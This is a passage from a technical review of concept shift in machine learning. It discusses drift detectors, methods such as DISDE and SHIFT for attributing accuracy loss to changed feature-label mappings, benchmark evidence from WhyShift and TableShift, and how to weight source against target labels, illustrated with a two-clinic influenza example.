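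*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared several detectors on streams of 20,000 cases. Halfway through each stream, either the features changed, the mapping changed, or nothing changed. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs where nothing changed. ADWIN, which compares error rates in the older and newer parts of a variable-length window, missed 60% of the changes in one of the two kinds of stream where the mapping changed. A D3-style detector found changes in the features within 1,000 cases but missed every change in the mapping.

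According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), the error rate is a reasonable guide to when a model needs updating but generally unsuitable for monitoring drift. The survey slightly overstates how well the error rate shows when to update. When only the features changed in Oda's experiment, retraining after each alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

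### Testing the mapping itself

A more direct test compares the labels of cases with the same features. For the two clinics, one could take all patients with fever and cough, shuffle which clinic each came from, recalculate the difference in influenza rates, and repeat this many times. If the mapping is the same in both clinics, the real difference should be typical of the shuffled differences.

With many features, few patients are exactly alike, so there are too few matching patients to shuffle time labels among. *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution* (2025) builds on a test that instead draws new time labels at random from the probability of each time given the features. This test allows the features to change over time, but it requires knowing that probability or approximating it well. A poor approximation could make an ordinary change in the features look like a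 changed mapping.

Oda's own monitor measures the two changes separately. Let Z indicate whether a case comes from an old or a recent window of data. The information that a case's features and label together give about Z is then

I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term on the right measures how well the features alone distinguish old cases from recent ones. The second measures how much the label adds, which is exactly zero if the mapping is unchanged, however much the distribution of features has changed. With equal numbers of patients from the two clinics, the features give 0.03 bits of information whether or not the mapping has changed, and the label adds 0.11 bits if it has.

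The monitor estimates both terms by training one classifier to predict Z from the features and another to predict Z from the features and label. In 40 runs, it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the right kind, but it took 500 to 1,650 cases to do so. The underlying equation holds for any data, but the perfect score is weak evidence about hospitals because most of the streams were artificial and the monitor's inventor ran the comparison.

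### How many labels it takes

If the only question is whether 80% or 30% of patients with fever and cough at the second clinic have influenza, ten diagnoses are enough. The clinic can test ten such patients at random and conclude that the mapping has changed if five or fewer have influenza. It would wrongly conclude this 3.3% of the time if the true share were 80%, and would miss the change 4.7% of the time if the true share were 30%. Since 70% of patients have the symptoms, the clinic would need to see about 14 patients to find ten to test.

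Smaller changes require far more labels. Suppose we want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the share is still 80%, and an 80% chance of noticing that it has fallen to p. The number of labelled patients with fever and cough is then approximately

n = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (0.8 − p)²

| New share with influenza | Labelled patients needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
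| 75% | 419 |
| 79% | about 10,000 |

The number of labels needed grows roughly as one over the squared difference, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many labels. The formula also assumes that the first clinic has enough data to establish that the old share is 80%. The changes that take the most labels to detect are often the least important, and the old rule remains the best one at every share in the table.

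Detecting a change is harder when there are many groups of patients and any of them might have changed. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, one false alarm is expected even if nothing has changed. To keep the overall chance near 5%, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% then takes 228 patients per group, or 4,560 across all 20 groups. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are far more possible groups than patients, so any practical method has to pool groups.

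### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Cai and colleagues pool cases to estimate how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from the changed mapping. Their method, DISDE, needs enough labelled target cases to evaluate the model, but not as many as training a new one would require.

Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the old model's error rates among source and target cases with features x. To compare them fairly, one has to average both over the same mix of cases, and every kind of case in that mix must occur in both populations. DISDE uses a shared distribution C that gives most weight to features common in both:

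C(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / [P_S(x) + P_T(x)]

The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to one. The rise in error then splits into three terms:

R_T − R_S = Σ [C(x) − P_S(x)] r_S(x)

 + Σ C(x) [r_T(x) − r_S(x)]

 + Σ [P_T(x) − C(x)] r_T(x)

The top line is large if the target has more of the cases that were already difficult in the source. The middle line compares the model's errors under the two mappings, with the mix of cases held fixed. The bottom line is large if the model does badly on cases that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

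DISDE estimates C with a domain classifier, a tool that reweighting can also use. Let π(x) be the classifier's probability that a case with features x comes from the target. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of cases from both populations, weighting source cases by π(x) and target cases by 1 − π(x) gives both groups the distribution C. For patients with fever and cough, π is 0.7/1.2 = 0.583, and for other patients it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. After weighting, 61% of patients in each clinic have the symptoms. The table gives the three terms in percentage points.

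| | Mapping unchanged | Mapping changed |
|---|---|---|
| Features, source to shared | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mapping | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Features, shared to target | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Total rise in error | 2.0 | 37.0 |

The last feature term grows from 0.9 to 5.5 points, although the features are the same in both versions, because it uses the target's error rates and fever with cough has become much harder to diagnose there. Cai and colleagues accept that the boundary between their two feature terms is somewhat arbitrary, and this example shows that a changed mapping can also affect these terms.

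The middle term measures changes in error, not changes in the mapping. If influenza had fallen only to 60% among patients with the symptoms, the term would be 12 points, even though the old rule would still be best. Changes in the mapping can also cancel out in the term if they raise the error for some patients and lower it for others.

Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to real data using the employment model from West Virginia. They created a changed mapping by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the fall to the mapping, with a standard error of about one point. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. Education also made the model more accurate overall, so some of this improvement may have come simply from adding a useful feature.

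In another test, they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The mapping should have been the same in both groups, and DISDE attributed almost none of the drop in accuracy to a change in the mapping. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

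DISDE also helped explain why alignment had failed on satellite images. The task was to classify how people use land or buildings. The source images were from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards, with the regions of the world in different proportions. A model trained the ordinary way was less accurate on the newer images, and a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) did no better on them. The table gives the lost accuracy in percentage points for all four models.

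| | Employment, education missing | Employment, trained on people up to 25 | Satellite images, ordinary training | Satellite images, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, source to shared | 0.78 | 0.23 | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Mapping | 6.29 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features, shared to target | 1.35 | 17.21 | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 8.42 | 17.43 | 7.40 | 7.03 |

For the satellite images, "features" means each network's internal representation. DANN reduced the loss from differing features from 7.4 to 1.7 points, as intended. But the same representation now went with different labels in the two periods, causing a 5.3-point loss that did not occur with ordinary training. This is direct evidence that matching the features can create a changed mapping, as the theory of alignment predicts. However, the evidence comes from one dataset, and the standard error of 0.4 points does not include variation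 between datasets.

### Finding the features and subgroups responsible

DISDE gives one number for the mapping, but a developer may need to know which part of it changed. *Why Did the Model Fail?* (2023) divides the change in performance among the separate mechanisms that generate the data. It treats the mechanisms as players in a cooperative game, with the change in performance as their joint payoff. The Shapley value, the standard way to divide that payoff, averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join.

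For the two clinics, averaging over the two orders attributes 7 of the 37 points to the patient mix and 30 to the mapping. With more detailed mechanisms, such as how each symptom depends on age and disease, the same calculation can point to a single variable. But one has to know the causal graph, meaning which variables affect which.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with a method called SHIFT. It also looks for subgroups with large losses, which a small average loss can hide. For example, an average loss of 2 percentage points could come from a 20-point loss for a tenth of the patients and no loss for the rest.

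SHIFT has two stages. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter. For the mapping, the null hypothesis is that no sufficiently large subgroup A has a loss above the tolerance τ:

average of [r_T(x) − r_S(x)] over target cases in A ≤ τ

SHIFT uses half of the data to estimate both error rates and pick out the subgroup where the difference seems to exceed τ. It then tests that subgroup on the other half, since a subgroup chosen for its bad results would look bad partly by chance on the data used to choose it. A similar test covers changes in the features.

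If SHIFT finds a harmful change, its second stage tests whether a few variables can explain it. For the mapping, it tests whether the new probability of the label depends only on those variables and the old probability. SHIFT flags the variables if the data fail to rule this out. A small dataset will often fail to rule out a bad explanation, so a flag can be weak evidence that the variables explain the change.

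In one simulation with 8,000 labelled cases from each population, SHIFT detected a changed mapping in a subgroup 56% of the time. Two standard tests for differences between distributions detected it 26% and 6% of the time. Changes confined to a subgroup can be hard to detect, since even SHIFT missed this one 44% of the time.

Singh and colleagues then applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. The model was trained in Nebraska and lost 13.7 points of accuracy when used in Louisiana. SHIFT found harmful changes in both the features and the mapping. The loss was 19.4 points in the subgroup it identified for the mapping, which made up about half of the Louisiana data. Demographic variables could explain both changes. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables gave an AUC of 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining it for everyone.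 The 95% intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

Their second case is more convincing because they found the cause. A model that predicts unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it was moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for changes in both the features and the mapping was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the change in the features no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. They do not report whether the change in the mapping also disappeared.

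A region-finding algorithm from the WhyShift benchmark has a similar purpose. All such methods need someone who understands the data, because a finding like "emergency visits explain the change" could mean that sicker patients are arriving or that someone has altered a database query.

### When the populations do not overlap

None of these comparisons works for cases that occur in only one population, because the other population's mapping is arbitrary there, as Chen and Xia prove. Suppose the first clinic never treats infants, while infants make up 10% of the second clinic's patients and 60% of those infants have influenza. The gap between the two mappings for infants could then be anything from 0 to 60 percentage points, adding 0 to 6 points to the average gap.

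DISDE avoids the problem by giving such patients no weight when comparing mappings, and Oda's monitor reports "incomparable" when the overlap is too small.

Chen and Xia instead compare each source case with nearby target cases. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, where the cost of moving a case is the distance between its old and new features. The result is a pairing γ*(x_S, x_T), which gives the share of cases that move from x_S to x_T. Their measure of concept shift is the average distance between the paired label distributions. With two labels, it is

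Σ γ*(x_S, x_T) × |P_S(Y=1|x_S) − P_T(Y=1|x_T)|

The measure adds a small penalty to the transport cost that favours spreading each case over several partners, which guarantees a unique pairing. Without the penalty, if the features have the same distribution in both populations, every case pairs with one that has identical features, and the measure reduces to the usual average gap between the mappings.

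When the feature distributions differ, the measure also includes the effect of that difference. To turn the first clinic's patients into the second's, 20% of them have to move from "no symptoms" to "fever and cough". If the mapping is unchanged, their probability of influenza is 10% before the move and 80% after it, so the measure is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 even though no patient's diagnosis has changed. In the changed clinic, the measure is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.29.

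An estimator of the measure compares individual labels because each case has one observed label, not a probability. These labels can differ even when the mapping is the same. Two patients with fever and cough from identical clinics have different diagnoses 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. For two patients without those symptoms, the figure is 18%. The table shows the effect for large samples and a very small penalty.

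| | Second clinic identical to the first | Different patient mix, same mapping | Different patient mix, changed mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between mappings, over target patients | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Chen and Xia's measure | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Their estimate | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Chen and Xia prove that the overestimate disappears if the features determine the label, and give an upper limit on it otherwise. For two identical copies of the first clinic, that limit is 0.71, which is too loose to help. A large value is therefore evidence of a changed mapping only if the labels are not very noisy and nearby cases within each population have similar labels.

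The measure is more useful for bounding the target error. If the model's predictions change smoothly with the features, its target error is at most the sum of its source error, a multiple of the transport cost, and a multiple of the measure. For the changed clinic, this sum is 15% + 20% + 29% = 64%, and the true error is 52%. This bound is slightly looser than Zhao and colleagues' 60%, but it also works when the supports do not match.

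Chen and Xia applied their method to a competition to predict the temperatures at which enzymes lose their structure. They used 60 enzyme families as the source and each of the other 120 as a target. Their bounds followed the actual errors well, and they conclude that a large concept shift between families caused the competitors' poor results. They may well be right, but the measure alone cannot establish this, because a family with unfamiliar features can also produce a high value when the mapping is the same.

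### Labels that arrive late

No method that uses target labels can detect a changed mapping before those labels arrive. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected a changed mapping after 2,300 cases instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it took 3,300. The delays had no effect on detecting changes in the features.

Suppose the changed clinic sees 20 patients a day and laboratory results take two weeks. DDM needs about 65 diagnoses, or just over three days of patients, so it declares drift after about 17 days, when the clinic has seen about 345 patients. The old rule's error rate is 28 percentage points higher than the best rule's, so by then it has made about 97 extra misdiagnoses. With immediate results, it would have made about 18 extra misdiagnoses before DDM declared drift.

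*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested an alarm that used labels to detect a fall in precision. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were available immediately, but it never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

A delay that depends on the label can also distort the results. Suppose a positive influenza test reaches the records within a day, while doctors take weeks to rule influenza out. After a week, the changed clinic might have all the positive results for patients with fever and cough but only half of the negative ones. Influenza would then appear in 30/(30 + 35) = 46% of the available records, although the true share is 30%.

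### Labels that exist only for selected cases

Some labels never arrive. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes late and missing labels together by giving each case t an observation time o_t, which is infinite if the label never arrives. At any moment, only cases whose observation time has passed can help detect a change. Whether conclusions drawn from those cases are correct depends on why the other labels are missing.

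If selection depends only on the recorded features, the labelled cases still show the correct mapping for the groups they come from. Suppose the second clinic tests only patients whom the old rule flags, and chooses among them at random. It will soon find that 30% of patients with fever and cough have influenza, but it cannot detect a change among patients the rule does not flag.

Selection that depends on unrecorded information can hide the change completely. Suppose that doctors at the changed clinic choose whom to test by looking at the patient, and are good at it. Among patients with fever and cough, they test 80% of those who have influenza and 10% of those who don't. The share of positive tests is then

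0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

The estimate of 77% is so close to the first clinic's 80% that the old mapping would seem to hold. More tests of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

Even without knowing how the doctors choose whom to test, we can bound the share of patients with fever and cough who have influenza. The doctors test 31% of these patients, and 24% of all such patients test positive. The share is therefore 24% if none of the untested patients have influenza and 93% if all of them do. This range includes both 30% and 80%, so we cannot tell from these tests whether the mapping has changed. Testing ten patients with fever and cough at random, whatever their doctors suspect, would usually settle the question.

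## How common changed mappings are in real data

Measuring how often mappings change requires labelled cases from many pairs of populations. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs from five tabular datasets, which have a row for each case and a column for each feature. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, whether they lived at the same address a year earlier, and whether they have public health insurance. The other two are about traffic and are used to predict whether an accident will cause a long delay and whether a taxi ride will take more than 30 minutes.

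The resulting benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings. Each has one source, such as California, and most have several targets, such as the other states. Eighteen settings compare places, two compare years, and two are artificial. The researchers tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They also used DISDE to estimate how much of each loss of accuracy came from changes in the features and how much from changes in the mapping. They did this with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is usually among the most accurate methods for tabular data. They concluded that changes in the mapping were the most common kind of shift in these data.

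### Large losses of accuracy

In the main result, DISDE attributed more than half of the loss to the mapping in 87.2% of the pairs where XGBoost lost more than 8 points of accuracy, and more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%. The lower figure probably comes from an appendix table that covers all 22 settings and every loss above 5 points, where the mapping accounts for most of the loss in 280 of 350 pairs (80%). One row of that table must be wrong, because it lists 31 pairs for a setting with only 13 targets. Without that row, the share is 85%.

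The main text gives 169 as the number of pairs with large losses, but according to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs in the settings the paper concentrates on. The paper does not state how many had large losses. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 47, with 41 pairs above 50% and 33 above 60%. If 47 is right, accuracy fell by 8 points or less in more than two thirds of the 169 pairs.

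The 87.2% is the probability that a changed mapping was the main cause once a model had already lost a lot of accuracy, not the probability that the mapping differs between two places. Without diagnoses from the second clinic, the old rule is the better choice as long as the probability of the changed mapping is below 60%. Someone who used 87.2% as that probability would drop the rule. But only about 41 of the 169 pairs, or 24%, had a large loss that came mainly from the mapping, and at 24% the old rule is still the better choice. Clinics may be quite unlike states, though. If target labels reveal a large loss, the 87.2% is a good reason to investigate the mapping first.

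The attribution also depends on the model. In the changed clinic, the change in the mapping accounts for 30.4 points of the rise in the old rule's error. A model that never diagnosed influenza would have an error of 45% in the source and 24% in the changed clinic, and DISDE would attribute a 30.4-point fall in its error to the same change in the mapping. The choice of shared distribution matters less in this example. Liu and colleagues describe two alternatives to the one they used: the smaller of the two populations' probabilities for each x, and the sum of the two wherever they are similar enough. For the clinics, the mapping's share of the rise in error is between 81% and 84% under all three choices. Cai and colleagues also found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

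Mappings did not change everywhere. The comparisons between years used data on public health insurance in New York and California from 2010 onwards, and every loss above 5 points in them came mainly from changes in the features. Most losses of that size in the traffic accident data also came mainly from changes in the features when the source was California, Florida or Minnesota.

Demographic groups within the same dataset also had similar mappings. To measure this, the researchers calculated the relative regret, which is the old model's target error divided by the lowest target error that the same kind of model could reach, minus one. For the old rule in the two clinics, it is

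Mapping unchanged: 0.17 / 0.17 − 1 = 0%

Mapping changed: 0.52 / 0.24 − 1 = 117%

In five datasets often used to study demographic groups, a model trained on the largest group (for example white men) had only a small relative regret on the smallest (for example non-white women). These datasets therefore hardly test whether a method can handle a changed mapping.

### From California to Puerto Rico

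The paper's most detailed case is a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The researchers trained it on data from California, where it was about 81% accurate. In Puerto Rico, it was 72% accurate. They reported a drop of 10.3 points and used DISDE to attribute 89% of it to the changed mapping.

To find out who was affected, they developed a simple algorithm:

1. Weight the source and target cases so that they have the same mix of features, as DISDE does.
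2. Train one model on the weighted source cases and another on the weighted target cases.
3. For each case, calculate how far apart the two models' predictions are. Call this D.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts D from the features, and pick out the branches where D is largest.

An ordinary decision tree is suitable for the last step because it chooses splits that make the values of D within each branch as similar as possible. The variance of D has two parts:

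Var(D) = E[Var(D | branch)] + Var(E[D | branch])

The left side is fixed, so the split that minimizes the variance within branches also maximizes the difference between them. For the two clinics, D is 0.5 for patients with fever and cough and 0 for the rest, so the tree would need only one split.

In Puerto Rico, the largest differences were among college-educated people who worked full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With a neural network instead of XGBoost, the group was again college-educated people who worked full time, but it was no longer defined by occupation.

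They then added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California, choosing the 250 either at random from the whole population or only from the affected group. Across five learning methods, the cases from the affected group were more effective, and tests with 100, 200 and 300 extra cases gave similar results. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted approach, though, because finding the group also requires labels from Puerto Rico. The researchers had 4,000 labelled cases from after deployment, which could also be used directly for training. With only a few hundred, XGBoost overfitted the target data, so they had to find the group with a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees.

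The affected occupations suggested a missing feature. Work in law, finance or education depends on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. The survey asks how well people speak English, so the researchers added the answers to the features. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 72% to 80%, with all 22 methods improving there, while accuracy in California hardly changed. When South Dakota was the target instead, the same feature made no significant difference, as one would expect if people with similar recorded features earn less there for reasons unrelated to language.

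The researchers suggest that the mapping is roughly the same in California and Puerto Rico once English proficiency is among the features. Their own figures are hard to reconcile with this. In Puerto Rico, 89.4% of the people in the dataset fall into the lower income group, compared with 58.9% in California. Someone who predicted a low income for everybody in Puerto Rico would therefore be right 89.4% of the time. The error rates there are

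Original model: 28.2%

Model with English proficiency: 20.3%

Low income for everyone: 10.6%

If the mapping were the same, a model that had learned it well would do at least as well as giving everyone the same answer. The new model has an excess error of at least 20.3 − 10.6 = 9.7 percentage points, so either the mapping still differs considerably, or the model learned it badly for the kinds of people common in Puerto Rico and rare in California. The loss of accuracy looks small because incomes are much easier to predict in Puerto Rico, where a good model should be more accurate.

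English proficiency may also have improved the model's accuracy without affecting earnings in Puerto Rico. Suppose Californians who speak little English tend to have low incomes, and Puerto Ricans have low incomes because of the local economy. The new feature would then lead the model to predict more low incomes in Puerto Rico, which would make it more accurate. The improvement in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that English proficiency was a missing cause.

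### Does a better model at home do better elsewhere?

Earlier research, mostly on images, found that models with higher accuracy in the source also have higher accuracy in the target, and that the relationship is nearly linear. If this always held, developers could choose a model for a new place using source data alone. Liu and colleagues tested whether it did for seven pairs, with up to 200 configurations of each of the 22 methods. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains.

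| Task, source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share attributed to the mapping | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
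| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The link was much weaker in the five pairs where the changed mapping accounted for most of the loss. Among those five, however, R² was highest for the taxi rides, where the changed mapping accounted for all of the loss.

The two-clinic example shows why the pattern is not more regular. One yes-or-no symptom allows only four rules, and the table gives the accuracy of each.

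| Rule | Source | Target, mapping unchanged | Target, mapping changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose influenza if X=1 | 85% | 83% | 48% |
| Never diagnose influenza | 55% | 41% | 76% |
| Always diagnose influenza | 45% | 59% | 24% |
| Diagnose influenza if X=0 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

For these rules, R² is 0.84 when the mapping is unchanged and below 0.01 when it has changed. But if the share of patients with fever and cough who have influenza had fallen only from 80% to 60%, R² would be 0.99, because the rules would keep the same order. A changed mapping removes the correlation only if it changes which models perform well.

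*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education, health and voting, and found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict WhyShift, because the figure pools all the tasks. A task that is easy in the source is usually fairly easy in the target too, which produces a correlation even if source accuracy is useless for choosing between two models for the same task. WhyShift compares models for the same source and target, which is the comparison a developer has to make.

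Benchmark results also seem to conflict on what causes accuracy to drop. In TableShift, source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained over 99% of the variation in target accuracy. The four tasks whose label frequencies changed most also lost the most accuracy, from 11 to 34 points, while no other task lost more than 6.3. The researchers found no clear relation between these losses and their measure of concept shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that the variation that label frequencies did not explain might have more to do with the features than with the mapping.

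Part of this disagreement comes from giving different names to the same change. When the features stay much the same, a label's frequency can change only if the mapping does, as in the comparison of sepsis definitions. People in California and Puerto Rico have fairly similar recorded characteristics, but 41% are in the higher income group in California and 11% in Puerto Rico. An analysis in the style of TableShift would record this as a large change in the label distribution, while DISDE records it as a change in the mapping, and both are correct. But Gardner and colleagues also measured concept shift separately and found no clear effect, which is some evidence against treating the WhyShift result as typical of all tabular data.

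The results also depend on which populations are compared. In TableShift's income task, which uses similar census data and compares regions of the United States, accuracy fell by only 1.25 points. Of WhyShift's 50 targets for the California income model, only 14 had a loss above 5 points. Neither benchmark is a random sample of the places where people use models. For example, Gardner and colleagues included a task in TableShift only if a well-tuned standard model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

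### How robust methods performed

Many of the methods in both benchmarks are meant to make models more robust. WhyShift includes five versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and several balancing methods, which weight or discard source cases to make the labels or certain groups equally common. The table gives the target accuracy of three ordinary methods, one version of DRO with the neural network as its base model, and label balancing with XGBoost as its base model.

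| Target | Logistic regression | Neural network | XGBoost | DRO | Label balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 73.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Hawaii | 76.9% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| Bogotá | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Louisiana | 66.3% | 66.4% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 69.7% |
| Oregon | 67.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| New York, 2017 | 66.7% | 70.5% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 71.3% |
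| Mostly older people | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 78.5% |

No method was consistently best. Compared with the ordinary neural network, this version of DRO did better for three targets and worse for four. Its results also varied a lot with its settings, and in Puerto Rico the differences between the averages were often no larger than the variation between runs. Label balancing did especially badly in Puerto Rico because it moved the model in the wrong direction, treating half of all people as having high incomes when the share was 41% in California and 11% in Puerto Rico.

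XGBoost and similar methods were often among the most accurate on the target data, but they lost about as much accuracy from source to target as the other methods did. They probably did well because they fitted the source better, not because they were more robust.

A November 2024 revision of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reaches a similar conclusion with 60,000 configurations. Its abstract describes the robust methods as no better than ordinary ones. For DRO, the choice of base model and how researchers selected its settings mattered more than the set of distributions it guarded against, even though that set defines the method.

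In TableShift, methods for learning from several labelled populations, including DANN and other forms of alignment, narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy mainly by lowering source accuracy. This would not help a hospital in the target population, whose patients would get as many wrong diagnoses as before. Methods designed for changes in label frequencies often reduced accuracy in both populations. Nastl and Hardt found similar results with models restricted to causal features, and put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where such methods succeed.

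*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that language models given no labelled examples predict poorly across targets whose mappings have changed by different amounts. They do so despite having general knowledge that a model trained on one table lacks, which might include the fact that incomes are lower in Puerto Rico.

Target labels made a clearer difference. In the Puerto Rico case, switching between three ways of choosing a model's settings with California data made little difference to the results. Choosing the settings by accuracy on labelled cases from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and the tree-based methods. So DRO could produce a better model for Puerto Rico, but the California data didn't indicate which settings would produce it.

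### Images and text

Liu and colleagues expect changed mappings to be less common for images and text than for tables. A row in a census table leaves out most of what determines someone's income, but a photograph of a dog usually contains everything a person needs to label it "dog". Whatever is missing from the photograph then makes no difference to the label, so under the missing-variable formula, a change in how often it occurs cannot change the mapping. Liu and colleagues make an exception for very noisy labels.

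The satellite images that Cai and colleagues studied support this, since almost none of the drop in performance with ordinary training came from a changed mapping. After alignment, however, most of the drop did come from a changed mapping, so the argument applies to the complete input and not to the features a network keeps.

The argument also does not account for labels that depend on something outside the input, such as a website's harassment policy or the current version of the SOFA score, which was revised in October 2025. These examples show that the mapping from text to labels can change, but not that it often does.

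The argument is therefore convincing for recognising objects and much less so for moderation or questions about current facts. For medical images, it depends on where the label comes from. A label that records what a radiologist sees in the scan resembles the case of the dog photograph, but if the label is the result of a later biopsy, the scan may leave out almost as much relevant information as a row of census data does.

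### Medical data

WhyShift's economic and traffic data are a weak basis for conclusions about clinics, and Liu and colleagues name medicine as a field for future work. TableShift has seven health tasks, including predicting sepsis, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. A standard model lost between 3.4 and 6.3 points of accuracy on each of them, which is below WhyShift's 8-point threshold. Gardner and colleagues did not measure how much of each loss came from changes in the features and how much from a changed mapping.

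The populations in these tasks also differ in unusual ways. The sepsis task, for example, separates patients by how long they have been in hospital, and the hypertension task by body mass index. Doctors routinely record these variables, so a model could in principle take them into account. But two clinics can also differ in ways nobody has recorded, such as which infections are circulating.

The readmission study by Singh and colleagues is closer to the two-clinic example. They moved a model from one hospital to another and found harmful changes in both the features and the mapping. But one pair of hospitals is too few to estimate how often mappings change, and the leading explanation in this case was a difference in how the two hospitals extracted their data. Data from several dozen hospitals that defined the label and extracted the features in the same way could give an estimate comparable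 to WhyShift's.

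## Updating a model with a few target labels

Suppose the second clinic has confirmed the diagnoses of 20 patients with fever and cough, and six of them (30%) have influenza. The first clinic has 1,000 such patients, and 800 of them (80%) have it. In the pooled data, 806 of 1,020 patients (79%) have it. The new cases barely change the share, so a model retrained on the pooled data would still diagnose influenza.

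The 20 target patients alone give an estimated influenza share of 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to choose a diagnosis, because if the true share is 30%, the chance that more than half of a sample of 20 has influenza is only 1.7%.

### How much weight the source deserves

Pooling and ignoring the source are two extremes. Let w be the weight on the source estimate and 1 − w the weight on the target estimate. Let v_S and v_T be the variances of the two estimates (their squared standard errors), and let Δ be the true difference between the two mappings. The combined estimate is off by wΔ on average, because the source estimates the wrong quantity. Its mean squared error is the square of this bias plus the variance:

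MSE(w) = w²Δ² + w²v_S + (1 − w)²v_T

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = v_T / (v_T + v_S + Δ²)

For the changed clinic, v_T is 0.0105, v_S is 0.00016 and Δ² is 0.25, so w is 0.04. If the target share were 75% instead of 30%, w would be 0.78. The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the square root of its mean squared error) in percentage points.

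| | True target share 30% | True target share 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients alone | 50.0 | 5.2 |
| All patients pooled | 49.0 | 5.1 |
| Target patients alone | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Best weight | 10.0 | 4.6 |

The best mixture is little better than the 20 target patients alone when the mapping has changed a lot, and little better than the source sample alone when it has changed only a little. With unlimited source data, v_S is zero and the lowest mean squared error is v_TΔ² / (v_T + Δ²), which is at least half the smaller of v_T and Δ².

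*Help Me Help You* (2024) proves a similar limit for linear models that predict a number. In the worst case, the excess error of any method is at least a constant times

min{dσ²/n_T, ε₀}

where d is the number of features, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, n_T the number of labelled target cases, and ε₀ the most excess error that the best source model may have in the target. The number of source cases does not appear.

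The best weight depends on Δ, which also has to be estimated from target labels. The formula's denominator equals the average squared gap between the two estimates, so one can estimate the weight by dividing v_T by the square of the observed gap and capping the result at 1. For the changed clinic, this again gives 0.0105/0.25 = 0.04. But small changes are hard to estimate. If the true share is 75%, the estimated weight is 1 when 15 of the 20 patients have influenza and 0.3 when 12 do. A sample with 12 or fewer would occur about one time in ten.

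A clinic could instead use the typical gap between earlier pairs of clinics. If that gap were 10 points, w would be 0.51, and the estimate for the changed clinic would be 55%. The clinic would keep diagnosing influenza because, given the earlier gaps, such a large change would look like chance in a small sample. With 40 target patients and the same 30% share, the estimate would be 47%, and the diagnosis would change.

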